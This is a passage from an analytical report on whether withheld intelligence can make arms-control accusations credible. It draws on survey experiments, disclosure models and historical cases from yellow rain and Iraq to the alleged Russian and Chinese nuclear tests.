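In October 2024, Chaudoin and Lim surveyed 6,742 people in Turkey, India, Indonesia and South Africa. None of these countries had joined the sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, and an accuser might hope to win any of them over.

Respondents first estimated the chance that Russia had broken the laws of war in the previous five years, and rated how much they trusted the United States and the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes. A control group then read one sentence saying that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. Two other groups read that sentence and a second one, which said that Russian leaders had been accused of war crimes. One group read that the United States had made the accusation, and the other that the ICC had. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed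 war crimes.

The average answer was 68.7 in the control group, which received no accusation. The American accusation lowered it slightly, by 2.1 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 3.7. The ICC's accusation lowered it by 0.3 points, an effect indistinguishable from zero.

The effects differed between groups, which the averages do not show. Chaudoin and Lim split the respondents in each country at the median, by how much they trusted the accuser and how guilty they already thought Russia was. The table shows by how many points each accusation raised or lowered belief that Russian leaders were guilty. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the accusation made no difference.

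| Respondents | ICC accusation | American accusation |
|---|---|---|
| More trusting of the accuser, less sure of guilt | +2.8 (p = 0.08) | −0.3 (p = 0.83) |
| More trusting, more sure of guilt | −0.7 (p = 0.59) | −0.7 (p = 0.59) |
| Less trusting, less sure of guilt | −0.8 (p = 0.53) | −3.2 (p = 0.02) |
| Less trusting, more sure of guilt | −3.0 (p = 0.06) | −4.4 (p < 0.01) |

The results for the International Criminal Court (ICC) fit the model well. The court persuaded people who trusted it and had doubted Russia's guilt, but it made people who distrusted it and had believed in Russia's guilt less convinced. Neither effect is quite statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is (p < 0.01).

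The American results fit the model less well. It predicts that trusting doubters should move furthest towards belief in guilt, but they didn't move at all. How the groups were formed may explain part of this. Average trust in the United States was only 36 out of 100 in Turkey, so someone could be in the more trusting half of the country and still think American claims were usually false.

Chaudoin and Lim also write that the American accusation reduced support for measures such as sanctions. But support fell by an average of only about 0.02 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.04, so the fall could easily be due to chance. All the effects may be somewhat understated because many respondents did not read closely. When asked afterwards who had made the accusation, only 57 per cent chose the correct answer from three options.

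Reading the US accusation also lowered trust in the United States by about 1.5 points out of 100, while reading the ICC's raised trust in the court by about 1.8 points. The model does not explain this difference, since both accusers said the same thing. Trust in the ICC rose slightly, if at all, among people who had doubted Russia's guilt, although the model implies it should have fallen.

The researchers suggest that an accusation from a court also implies that somebody followed a procedure, weighed evidence and heard the other side. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a government could gain credibility by showing how it reached a conclusion, even if it could not show the evidence. The United States has such a procedure for its compliance report, but the accusations of 2019 and 2026 first came in speeches.

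### From war crimes to nuclear tests

By October 2024, journalists and survivors had been documenting killings in Ukraine for two and a half years, and the ICC had issued a warrant for President Putin's arrest, so one more sentence about war crimes was unlikely to change many minds. An accusation of secret testing at Lop Nur might change more, because few people in Jakarta or Johannesburg probably had a firm opinion about what happened there. But they would also have to judge the accusation almost entirely by their opinion of the accuser, so an accuser they distrust might do itself more harm.

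The experiment also gave participants no evidence, so it shows that the accuser's identity matters when people hear a bare claim, but not whether publishing proof would have overcome their distrust. It also took place before the American election of November 2024. Chaudoin and Lim cite later polling in over 100 countries that put China's net popularity 19 points above America's, so the 2026 accusation probably met a more sceptical audience.

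Surveys of citizens are weak evidence of how governments will respond to an accusation. A foreign ministry has its own analysts and can ask Washington for a private briefing. A government can also believe an accusation and do nothing because it needs the accused country's oil. Public opinion limits what elected leaders can do, but the public seldom cares much about technical details such as the yield of an underground explosion.

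Some evidence suggests that officials and citizens respond to accusations in similar ways. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) ran nearly the same experiment on about 2,800 Americans and 285 government officials, mainly from foreign and defence ministries. Participants read that an unnamed country had reportedly invaded a neighbour or imprisoned its opponents. Some then read the country's reply, and some of those also read a rebuttal from a United Nations expert body.

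Among the American public, a flat denial by the accused country reduced support for punishing it by a fifth of a standard deviation, even though denials are easy to make. Admitting the act but pleading special circumstances, such as a terrorist threat, reduced support further. The UN's rebuttal cancelled the effect of a denial but only part of the effect of a plea. Officials showed much the same pattern, although the effect of denials on them was less certain (p = 0.07).

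The sample of officials was far from ideal. Morse and Pratt contacted about 22,000 people on LinkedIn, and only 2 per cent took part. More than half of the participants worked for the US government, which is the accuser in the nuclear cases. Officials from Asia and Africa seemed more receptive to denials than Western officials and less receptive to pleas of special circumstances, but with so few people, both differences could be due to chance.

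The experiment's result for denials is unfavorable to an accuser with secret evidence, because the UN body overcame the denial by citing physical evidence and eyewitnesses. When Russia and China denied the American charges of nuclear testing, no international body could cite such evidence to rebut them.

Private companies can sometimes provide outside confirmation. In *Private Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) argue that satellite firms and other private groups now give the public another way to check government claims. In *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, they also credit commercial imagery with exposing a Chinese weapons build-up. But satellite images are little help with very small nuclear tests.

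### What should an audience infer from withheld evidence?

Chaudoin and Lim leave out what an audience might conclude from the absence of information, reasoning that news readers seldom think about articles nobody wrote. That is sensible for most news, but an accuser who claims to have evidence and refuses to show it draws attention to the missing evidence.

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who know how good their product is and can either prove it or say nothing. The same reasoning applies to an accuser who can either publish its evidence or withhold it. Suppose the quality of the evidence is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (worthless) and 1 (conclusive), and publishing it does the accuser no harm. If all accusers kept quiet, the audience would assume average quality, 0.5, so any accuser with better evidence would publish. The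 evidence still hidden would then average 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until every accuser has a reason to publish except those whose evidence is worthless. A rational audience should therefore take a refusal to publish as a sign that the evidence is weak.

The conclusion changes when publishing is costly, as Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983. For an accuser with sensitive intelligence, the cost c is the adaptation cost, measured on the same scale as quality. Let t be the quality at which an accuser is indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet. Accusers with evidence below t keep quiet, so withheld evidence has an average quality of t/2. Publishing evidence of quality t is worth t − c. Setting this equal to t/2 gives t = 2c, so accusers withhold evidence of quality below 2c, and its average quality is c.

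| Cost of publishing (c) | Accusers withhold evidence below | Average quality of withheld evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 (nobody publishes) | 0.5 |

If disclosure has a cost of 0.2, a refusal still lowers the audience's estimate of the evidence's quality from 0.5 to 0.2. But the audience can no longer conclude that the evidence is worthless, because an accuser with evidence of quality 0.39 would also have refused. At a cost of 0.5 or more, even an accuser with conclusive evidence withholds it, so the audience learns nothing from a refusal and should keep its original estimate.

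An audience has to judge how much damage publishing the evidence would do before it can interpret a refusal to publish, and the damage can differ between parts of a single accusation. Since China already receives the recording from Makanchi, Yeaw could probably have published his analysis of it without revealing much beyond American methods of signal processing, and sceptics can fairly fault him for not doing so. But if the claim that China used decoupling depends on an informant, publication would be very damaging, and the audience can infer almost nothing from the refusal about how good the evidence is.

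Usually only the accuser knows how much harm publishing its evidence would do, and an accuser with a weak case has a strong reason to exaggerate that harm. The simple model also assumes that the harm is the same for all evidence, but for small nuclear tests the most convincing evidence tends to be the most dangerous to publish. Suppose that an accuser can never publish evidence of quality above 0.8, because it would expose a source, but can publish anything weaker without harm. By the same reasoning as before, accusers with evidence between about 0.43 and 0.8 publish it. About a third of those who refuse have evidence above 0.8 and the rest have evidence below about 0.43, but the audience cannot tell which accusers are which.

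Another assumption, that everyone can see how good the evidence is once it is public, often fails for declassified intelligence. On 16 July 2026 President Trump released documents in a televised address that he said revealed weaknesses in American elections and Chinese acquisition of voter data. In a commentary carried by Columbia Gorge News, a professor of international affairs warned that a declassified record may be raw reporting, a fragment of a message, one source's claim or a draft assessment. A reader who doesn't know which it is can't tell how much it proves. If audiences can't recognise good evidence, an accuser who has it gains less by publishing, and a refusal to publish is weaker evidence of a bad case.

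### How people react to redactions and secrecy

Real audiences may not reason as they do in these models. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues tested how Americans react to visible gaps in government documents. They used the case of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed a fuel tank explosion, but a popular conspiracy theory holds that the US Navy accidentally shot the plane down and the government covered it up.

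The first experiment, in 2014, had 2,524 participants, who all read a short article that described both explanations. One group then read three official documents supporting the fuel-tank explanation. A second group read the same documents with black boxes added. The boxes covered only blank space, so both groups had the same information. A control group read old recipes instead. Everyone then answered five questions about the crash. The researchers combined each person's answers into a score from 1 to 6, with higher scores meaning stronger belief in the conspiracy.

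Readers might have been suspicious only because nobody explained the boxes. So in 2015 the researchers repeated the experiment with 2,515 new participants and told those who saw the boxes that the government had removed details to protect aviation safety and national security.

| Average belief in the conspiracy | 2014, no reason for the boxes | 2015, security reason for the boxes |
|---|---|---|
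| Read recipes | 2.60 | 2.64 |
| Read clean documents | 2.32 | 2.35 |
| Read documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 2.50 |

The clean documents reduced belief in the conspiracy in both experiments. The boxes undid about 70 per cent of this reduction in 2014 and about half in 2015. In the first experiment, 18 per cent of those who read clean documents leaned towards the conspiracy, compared with 24 per cent of those who saw boxes and 26 per cent of the control group. People spent almost the same time on both versions, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Nyhan and colleagues had expected the effect to be stronger among people inclined to believe conspiracy theories, but found no such difference.

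The boxes raised belief in the conspiracy by 0.19 points in the first experiment and by 0.14 in the second, which gave a security reason for them. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the two effects are statistically indistinguishable. The experiments also used different participants more than a year apart. They show that a security reason does not remove suspicion, but they can't show whether it reduces it.

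These results partly support Carnegie and Carson's view that scrubbed disclosures are hard to trust. But people who read the documents with redaction boxes were no more suspicious than people who read recipes, so releasing the redacted documents was no worse than releasing nothing. The experiment is also only loosely comparable to arms control accusations, because the government in it was defending itself. Readers who noticed the redactions could easily suppose that it was hiding its own guilt. When a government accuses someone else, readers might instead suppose that the redactions hide the best evidence.

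Secrecy can make information more convincing. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, people gave more weight to secret than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. The researchers wrote in The New York Times that people tend to overvalue information simply because it is secret.

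The two sets of findings are compatible. In the experiments on secret information, people could read the information, and labeling it secret made it seem better. In the Flight 800 experiments, they saw only that something was missing. An official who reads a classified file may therefore be too impressed by it, while a member of the public who sees the redacted version may be too suspicious. This could leave governments puzzled that outsiders find their claims unconvincing.

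Whether people accept secrecy also depends on why they think a government wants it. Myrick's *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* varied the reasons that governments gave for negotiating in secret. People generally disliked the secrecy, but they found it more legitimate when it protected sensitive information than when it served to avoid criticism at home. Governments that withhold evidence for an accusation say they are protecting sensitive information, but their critics suspect a motive closer to avoiding criticism.

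Governments can also release information without naming an official, as when two unnamed people told *The Washington Post* about the secret reports on Lop Nur. Two survey experiments in *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) suggest that this can be effective. Messages from anonymous officials raised public support for covert action more than messages from named officials, because people took anonymity as a sign that the operation would succeed. But the experiments measured people's support for their own government's operation, not their belief in a charge against another country, so a leak about Chinese testing might not have the same effect.

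Americans probably trust U.S. intelligence agencies more than many foreigners do. Lawfare's *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023–2024)* describes University of Texas polls from 2023 and 2024 in which most Americans considered the agencies vital and effective, although opinions differed by party. A diplomat from Indonesia or South Africa may see the same redactions and be less inclined to trust the agencies.

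Frequent disclosure may reduce this trust. The specialists Gioe and Morrell propose that the Director of National Intelligence certify before each release that the risk to sources is minimal, that the agencies have high confidence in the judgement or have said where they do not, that the information is believed to be true, and that the release is likely to work. The DIA's 2019 statement on Russian testing would have failed the rule on confidence. A commentary in Lawfare calls these rules sound but insufficient, arguing that Gioe and Morrell underestimate how tempted governments are to use intelligence for persuasion and how much this endangers the agencies' reputation for objectivity.

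## Which accusations have persuaded allies and third states?

Surveys can show how individuals react to an accusation, but a government's view has to be inferred from its statements, votes and actions. This section compares six American accusations: that the Soviet Union was supplying toxin weapons in Asia, that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, that Russia had built a forbidden missile, that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and that first Russia and then China had secretly tested nuclear weapons. These are a poor sample because they are all famous cases with long public records, which leaves out accusations that everyone quietly accepted or that nobody noticed. They also all come from one country, and the Ukraine warnings were about a coming invasion rather than a broken arms control agreement.

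A government endorses an accusation when it states itself that the violation took place. A government that only expresses concern takes no position on whether it did. Silence is harder to interpret, because a government may believe the accusation but want to avoid a quarrel with the accused state.

### Yellow rain

In the late 1970s Hmong refugees from Laos told aid workers and American officials that aircraft had sprayed their villages with a sticky yellow substance, and that people had fallen ill and died. Similar stories came from Cambodia and Afghanistan. On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of attacks with mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds. Such attacks would have broken the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The evidence was a single leaf and stem from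 Cambodia, in which a University of Minnesota laboratory had found three toxins.

In March 1982 Haig sent Congress a long public report attributing more than 10,000 deaths in the three countries to chemical and toxin attacks. The administration described its samples, gave laboratory results and summarised what refugees had said, disclosing much more than was disclosed in the later accusations about nuclear testing. Other governments obtained their own samples.

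Scientists used this openness to rebut the case. British government chemists found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen. American officials replied that the attackers had probably mixed in pollen to carry the toxin into people's lungs. But Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Thomas Seeley, an expert on bees, noticed that the pollen had lost its protein, as it does when a bee digests it. They proposed that yellow rain was the droppings of wild honeybees, which fly out of their nests in large numbers and defecate together. In 1984 they went to Thailand and were caught in such a shower. They published their account with three colleagues in *Scientific American* in 1985.

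Further testing also failed to confirm the toxin findings. The US Army's own laboratory tested dozens of samples and found none of the toxins, and the British laboratory at Porton Down found none either. In 1987 Julian Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Meselson wrote in *Foreign Policy* that an American government team sent to Southeast Asia to strengthen the case had been unable to confirm the refugees' reports.

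Few governments committed themselves in the meantime. The UN General Assembly had set up a group of experts in December 1980, but they could not enter the areas of the alleged attacks and had to interview refugees across the border. Their 1982 report allowed every member state to keep its existing view, because they found the allegations unproven but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence that someone had used a toxic chemical.

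The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and some researchers still defend part of it. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer argued in 2007 that the testimony and medical reports, taken together, pointed to some kind of chemical attack. Bee droppings explain the yellow spots, but that does not rule out gas attacks in Laos. The specific claim about mycotoxins was the part that outsiders could test, and it did not hold up.

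Outside scientists can be wrong too. In 1980 the United States suggested that an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk came from a weapons laboratory. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and for years the biologist Matthew Meselson found that explanation plausible. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and Meselson's own team then traced the victims to a narrow strip downwind of a military facility. Investigators could not prove the American suspicion correct until they were allowed into the city.

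### Iraq in 2003

In 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and in November 2002 it voted unanimously to send inspectors back. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, spent more than an hour showing the council why he thought Iraq was deceiving it.

Powell's presentation was the largest public display of secret evidence by an American government since the Cuban missile crisis. He played intercepted radio conversations between Iraqi officers, which revealed to Iraq that the Americans could hear them. In one, an officer told another to remove the expression "nerve agents" from his instructions. Powell also showed satellite photographs of bunkers with what he said were decontamination trucks beside them, and drawings of mobile germ weapons laboratories based on a defector's account. He argued that Iraq had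 bought aluminium tubes for enriching uranium.

Governments that already supported Washington welcomed the presentation. Ten central and eastern European countries, known as the Vilnius group, called the evidence compelling. All ten hoped to join NATO, and the US Senate would have to approve each new member, so their statement is a poor measure of the quality of the evidence. France, Russia and China said that the inspectors should continue their work. Three days later Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister, told an audience in Munich that included the American defence secretary, "Excuse me, I am not convinced."

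Published intelligence on Iraq failed to persuade enough third states in the UN Security Council in 2003, in what was probably the clearest test on record of whether such evidence can. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a further resolution to clear the way for war. It needed nine of the fifteen votes, and they could count on only four, their own and Bulgaria's. They lobbied the six uncommitted members (Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan) for weeks, failed to win enough of them, and withdrew the draft on 17 March without a vote. The invasion began three days later.

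One reason is that international inspectors were able to check the claims. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the council on 14 February that the movement of trucks and munitions at one of the photographed sites might have been routine. In March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that the tubes were probably for rockets. He also reported that documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger, which President Bush had alluded to in January, were forgeries.

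The accusation against Iraq was wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The defector, code-named Curveball by his German handlers, later admitted inventing the laboratories. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

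The recording about nerve agents is the most instructive because it was genuine. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied captured Iraqi documents for the American military, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the order was part of an effort to comply. Saddam Hussein had told his officers to make sure inspectors found nothing suspicious, so they were clearing out old instructions for weapons they no longer had. The government was innocent but expected nobody to believe it, so it behaved much as a guilty one would. An accuser can therefore publish a real intercept, giving its targets the chance to adapt, and still mislead both its audience and itself.

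Many governments that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons. They refused to support the resolution partly because they thought war was unjustified, so their refusal does not by itself show that they disbelieved the accusations.

### The missile that ended a treaty

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Bugos, American officials think Russia began developing the 9M729 cruise missile by about the mid-2000s and finished a full programme of flight tests in 2015.

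In 2013 the United States privately raised a suspected violation of the INF Treaty with Russia. It told its NATO allies in January 2014 and made the accusation public that July, but did not name the missile or say how it knew. At their summit in Wales that September, NATO's leaders called on Russia to comply fully and verifiably, but did not say that it had violated the treaty. Russia replied that it did not know which missile the Americans meant, which the United States could publicly refute only by revealing more of what it knew.

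For three years the United States gave more detail in private than in public. It told Russia the names of companies involved and the coordinates of tests, and it continued to brief its allies. In November 2017 Christopher Ford, then at the National Security Council, publicly named the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was below 500 kilometres, which narrowed the dispute to the missile's range.

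NATO's language hardened over time. In December 2017 the allies said that a Russian missile raised serious concerns. In July 2018 they said that, since Russia had given no credible answer, the most plausible assessment was that it was violating the INF Treaty. On 20 October President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. In late November the Dutch government told its parliament that it could confirm the missile's existence from its own intelligence. On 30 November Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, publicly explained how he thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty allowed a country to test a sea- or air-launched missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said Russia had tested the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 from a mobile one. Each test looked legal, but together they let Russia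 develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range.

On 4 December NATO's foreign ministers declared that Russia had developed and fielded the 9M729, a missile that violated the treaty. The 28 other governments had now fully endorsed the American accusation, nearly five years after the first briefing. The same day Washington gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, a delay that European governments had wanted. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019.

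The evidence that Russia had violated the INF Treaty was better by December 2018, but the allies' incentives had also changed. Before October, a European government that endorsed the charge was helping those in Washington who wanted to abandon the treaty. After Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, the treaty was probably lost whatever the allies said, and endorsing the charge let them blame Moscow and keep the alliance together. They may therefore have been convinced well before they endorsed it publicly.

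Third states were less persuaded, or less interested. Later that December, Russia proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on preserving the treaty. The Assembly rejected it by 46 votes to 43, with 78 states, nearly half of those taking part, abstaining. A vote on a Russian draft is only an indirect measure of whether states believed the accusation.

Better evidence came from the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 Reuters reported that, according to Ukraine, Russia had fired the 9M729 at the country 23 times since August, and one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If Ukraine's figures are right, the missile's range is more than twice what Russia claimed.

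### The warnings about Ukraine

In mid-October 2021, American intelligence officials told President Biden that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. In *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets*, Calabresi (2024) reconstructs the administration's response, mostly from interviews with the officials who carried it out. In early November, CIA director William Burns travelled to Moscow and told President Putin by telephone that Washington knew of his plans. On the way home, the American team gave EU and NATO partners a more detailed version of the intelligence.

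The United States had shown its allies classified evidence, but many of them did not believe its conclusion. An American official recalled the French and Germans replying that the Americans always overreacted and that Russia had too much to lose. Britain shared the American view.

Biden then told his officials to share more intelligence. They had found commercial satellite photographs of the same build-up that American spy satellites had photographed. They added some details from the secret briefing and gave the package to *The Washington Post*, which published it on 3 December. This scrubbed disclosure was unusually strong because anyone could buy a picture of the same field from a private company.

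American officials met more skepticism in February 2022, when they said that Russia was planning to stage an attack in eastern Ukraine and film fake victims as a pretext for war. Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, asked the State Department's spokesman for evidence, and the spokesman could only repeat the allegation. According to Calabresi, the White House concluded that such releases would work only if they were credible enough to overcome America's history of bad intelligence and propaganda. For that reason, among others, officials required that anything they released about the war rest on high-confidence assessments. They also began asking intelligence agencies to declassify single facts or maps instead of whole reports.

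On 17 February Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, told the Security Council step by step how he expected the invasion to unfold. Mindful of Powell's presentation on Iraq, he said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. An explosion in Donetsk the next day gave the separatist leaders a reason to call for Russian help. The invasion began on 24 February.

France and Germany had ample information and agreed with their allies about Russia's tanks, but disagreed with them about Putin's intentions, which photographs could not establish. In March General Thierry Burkhard, France's most senior military officer, told *Le Monde* that the Americans had been right, and that French analysts had thought the cost of conquering Ukraine would deter Putin. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

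Officials who ran the disclosure programme say that it delayed the invasion by at least a week and denied Russia its pretext. They are judging their own work, and the delay is hard to verify. The disclosures did not prevent the war. They may have helped allies agree quickly on sanctions, though the invasion itself must have helped much more.

Third states did not agree on how to respond even after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 2 March the General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5. India, South Africa and 33 other states abstained, although by then nobody could doubt that Russian troops were in Ukraine.

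The White House later used the same approach elsewhere, with mixed results. In September 2023 it published details of Serbian artillery and tanks gathering near Kosovo. European governments joined in pressing Serbia, Britain announced more troops for Kosovo, and the Serbian forces pulled back within days. The White House also spent months disclosing North Korean arms shipments to Russia, but the shipments continued.

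### How governments received the testing claims

The 2019 testing charge against Russia gave other governments little to respond to, since it included no date, yield or number of tests. No ally appears to have endorsed it publicly. It also came in the last months of the INF Treaty, when allies already had a Russian violation with better evidence to discuss. They may have been persuaded by private briefings, or may have heard nothing more than the public did.

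European governments have been more willing to criticise what Russia did openly. In 2024, the EU proposed that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty should "strongly regret" Russia's withdrawal of its CTBT ratification and call on Russia to uphold its testing moratorium (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). Governments can make that call without saying whether Russia has already broken the moratorium.

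The 2026 charge against China came with more detail and a larger diplomatic effort. After the speeches on 6 and 17 February, Yeaw took what he called newly declassified details to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 23 February. He also urged countries to press China and Russia on disarmament, according to the Associated Press's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He admitted that some countries might not fully trust American assessments and others might want to know more, and said he believed more would come.

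Diplomats at the conference on 6 February called the allegations new and concerning. Britain shared American concerns about the rapid growth of China's arsenal, and France stressed the need for agreement between the states with the largest arsenals, according to Reuters' account in GMA News, *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. Neither reported remark addresses the alleged test. Both countries came closest to supporting the accusation on 21 May, in a joint statement with the United States at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in New York. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the three governments endorsed work on detecting tests "of any yield" to ensure that nuclear powers keep to the zero-yield standard. The passage treats small secret tests as a real problem but does not name China or assert that anyone has cheated.

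**Germany and the EU.** The EU told the New York conference that "recent allegations about nuclear tests", together with talk of new testing and Russia's revoked ratification, made it more urgent to bring the CTBT into force. That conclusion holds whether or not the allegations are true. In August, Philipp Rombach of SWP wrote that Germany should seriously consider the possibility that China had cheated, and that Germany and Europe should make their own assessment of the evidence. Rombach was advising the German government, not stating its position. He also argued that if Beijing failed to respond openly, there would be strong grounds to conclude that the tremor was a secret test. That goes too far, because a secretive government might stay silent whether or not it had conducted a test.

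**Japan.** The day after Yeaw's talk at the Hudson Institute, Japanese and American officials in Washington discussed the alleged test at one of their regular meetings on how American nuclear weapons protect Japan. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. Discuss China's Alleged Nuclear Test* (2026) reports that Japanese officials called for a new arms control framework that includes both China and Russia, but not whether they accepted the charge. Japan had good reason to ask for more evidence at the meeting but little reason to comment on it publicly.

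**Non-aligned states.** In a working paper for the New York conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, expressed "deep concern" about public statements and preparations that pointed to a resumption of testing. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira read this as aimed at the United States. Before the conference opened, they thought the group "certain not to criticize China based on US claims".

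Non-aligned governments have not criticised Russia for the alleged secret act, but this is little evidence that they disbelieve the charge. They had also been reluctant to criticise Russia for revoking its ratification of the CTBT, which it did openly and by law, and which nobody disputes.

The pattern was similar for China's nuclear build-up, although the public evidence for it is much better. According to a summary in Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), only the United States, a group of European governments and the EU expressed concern about it in the general debate. Many developing countries complained about the modernisation of nuclear arsenals in general. Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for disarmament, called the testing accusation "unfounded" and a pretext for American tests, a stronger verdict than the seismic evidence supports.

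Yeaw repeated the accusation in his opening statement in New York. Flatoff and Kimball report that the United States then tried to remove language supporting the CTBT from the draft outcome document, but the large majority of states that support the treaty kept it in. The final draft urged the nuclear powers to ratify the treaty and keep to their moratoria. The conference ended without an agreed document, mainly because of a dispute over Iran. A few months earlier, the United States had cast the only vote against the annual CTBT resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. That opposition to the treaty makes it awkward for other states to support the United States when it accuses a country of breaking the test ban.

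China has used this to its advantage. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador told the same committee that the consensus against testing must not be challenged and that states must honour their moratoria, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). The non-aligned states say almost the same thing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also warned the General Assembly in August about the resumption of testing and said that even contemplating it was dangerous, according to Edith Lederer of the Associated Press.

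| Accusation | Evidence shown publicly | Allies | Third states | Later established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Samples, laboratory results, testimony | Mostly cautious | UN experts undecided | Toxin claim collapsed |
| Iraq, 2003 | Intercepts, photographs, a defector's account | Split | Too few won over for a resolution | False |
| 9M729, 2014–18 | Little at first; later the missile's name and the test method | Endorsed in 2018 | Many abstained on a related vote | Supported by reported use in Ukraine |
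| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Troop movements, commercial images, alleged plots | Split until the invasion | Most condemned the invasion afterwards | Invasion took place |
| Russian tests, 2019 | None | No known public endorsement | No known public endorsement | Unresolved |
| Chinese test, 2026 | Time, station and magnitude of a tremor | Concern, no known public endorsement | Concern directed at American testing | Unresolved |

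### Why did some accusations succeed?

Private briefings were not enough to persuade allies. NATO's members heard about the Russian missile in January 2014 but did not endorse the charge until December 2018, and several rejected the warning about Ukraine even after a detailed briefing. Briefings may still be necessary, because the Dutch and German governments probably would not have signed the December 2018 statement based only on what Washington had published. A briefed ally can also compare the claim with what it knows and ask questions over several years.

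An ally's own intelligence seems to matter more, and it can weaken the accuser's case. The Netherlands confirmed the missile from its own sources, but Britain's laboratory found no toxin in the yellow rain samples. Independent intelligence can also mislead. In 2021 French and German analysts had good intelligence of their own and still drew the wrong conclusion. An ally with independent evidence can offer a second opinion, which is valuable because it may differ from the accuser's.

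Few allies could independently confirm a very small nuclear test. The Arms Control Association cites a 2020 report in which Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote that the International Monitoring System might be able to detect blasts of a few tons or less at known test sites by comparing signals with recordings of past explosions. That would help an ally notice a tremor but not show that it was nuclear. Probably only a handful of governments have a source close enough to the Chinese programme to show that. The Polish Institute of International Affairs noted on 17 February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge.

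Publishing details lets others test an accusation, but whether the test supports it depends largely on whether the accusation is true. Powell published more detail than any of the other accusers but had the least success with the states he most needed to persuade. Commercial photographs supported what officials said about Russian troops, while pollen grains counted against the claims about yellow rain, and aluminium tubes against those about Iraq. Outsiders confirmed the tremor near Lop Nur but could not determine what it was.

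The accuser's record had a visible effect in 2022, when Blinken felt obliged to answer for the Iraq claims of 2003 and the White House tightened its rules for the same reason. The reception of the later charge against China shows little sign that Washington gained credibility when Russia's invasion of Ukraine proved it right, though a different administration made that charge and had already announced an interest in testing.

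Shared interests explain much about which states spoke up. The Vilnius group wanted to join NATO, and NATO members had a direct stake because Russian missiles could reach their capitals. Most third states had no such stake. In the testing cases, interests also give allies good reason to say nothing, even if the American evidence fully persuades them. Britain, France, Germany and Japan want the testing moratoria to survive, and declaring that China had tested would give Washington an argument for testing too. Russia might follow. Osugi notes that the Russian defence minister proposed preparing for tests after Trump's announcement in October 2025, and he fears a chain reaction of countries resuming testing.

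Only events reliably settled arguments about the facts. They did so within weeks for the Ukraine warnings and within about two years for Iraq, in both cases only because armies had crossed the border. The dispute over the 9M729 missile was settled only when Russia fired it at Ukraine. Nobody expects the question of Lop Nur to be settled this way, and as long as the site is closed, most governments will be unable to tell a true accusation from a mistaken one.

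Four older cases are too few to distinguish between six explanations, especially since the explanations overlap. The 9M729 accusation combined private briefings, allied intelligence, a named missile and a common interest, so its success does not show which of them mattered. None of the four cases shows third states changing sides because of American evidence alone. The uncommitted council members resisted Powell's case, and the vote on Ukraine came after Russia had invaded. Evidence may have moved some of these governments in private before they did what their interests required, but their public statements would look the same either way.

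## Can secret evidence be shared without being published?

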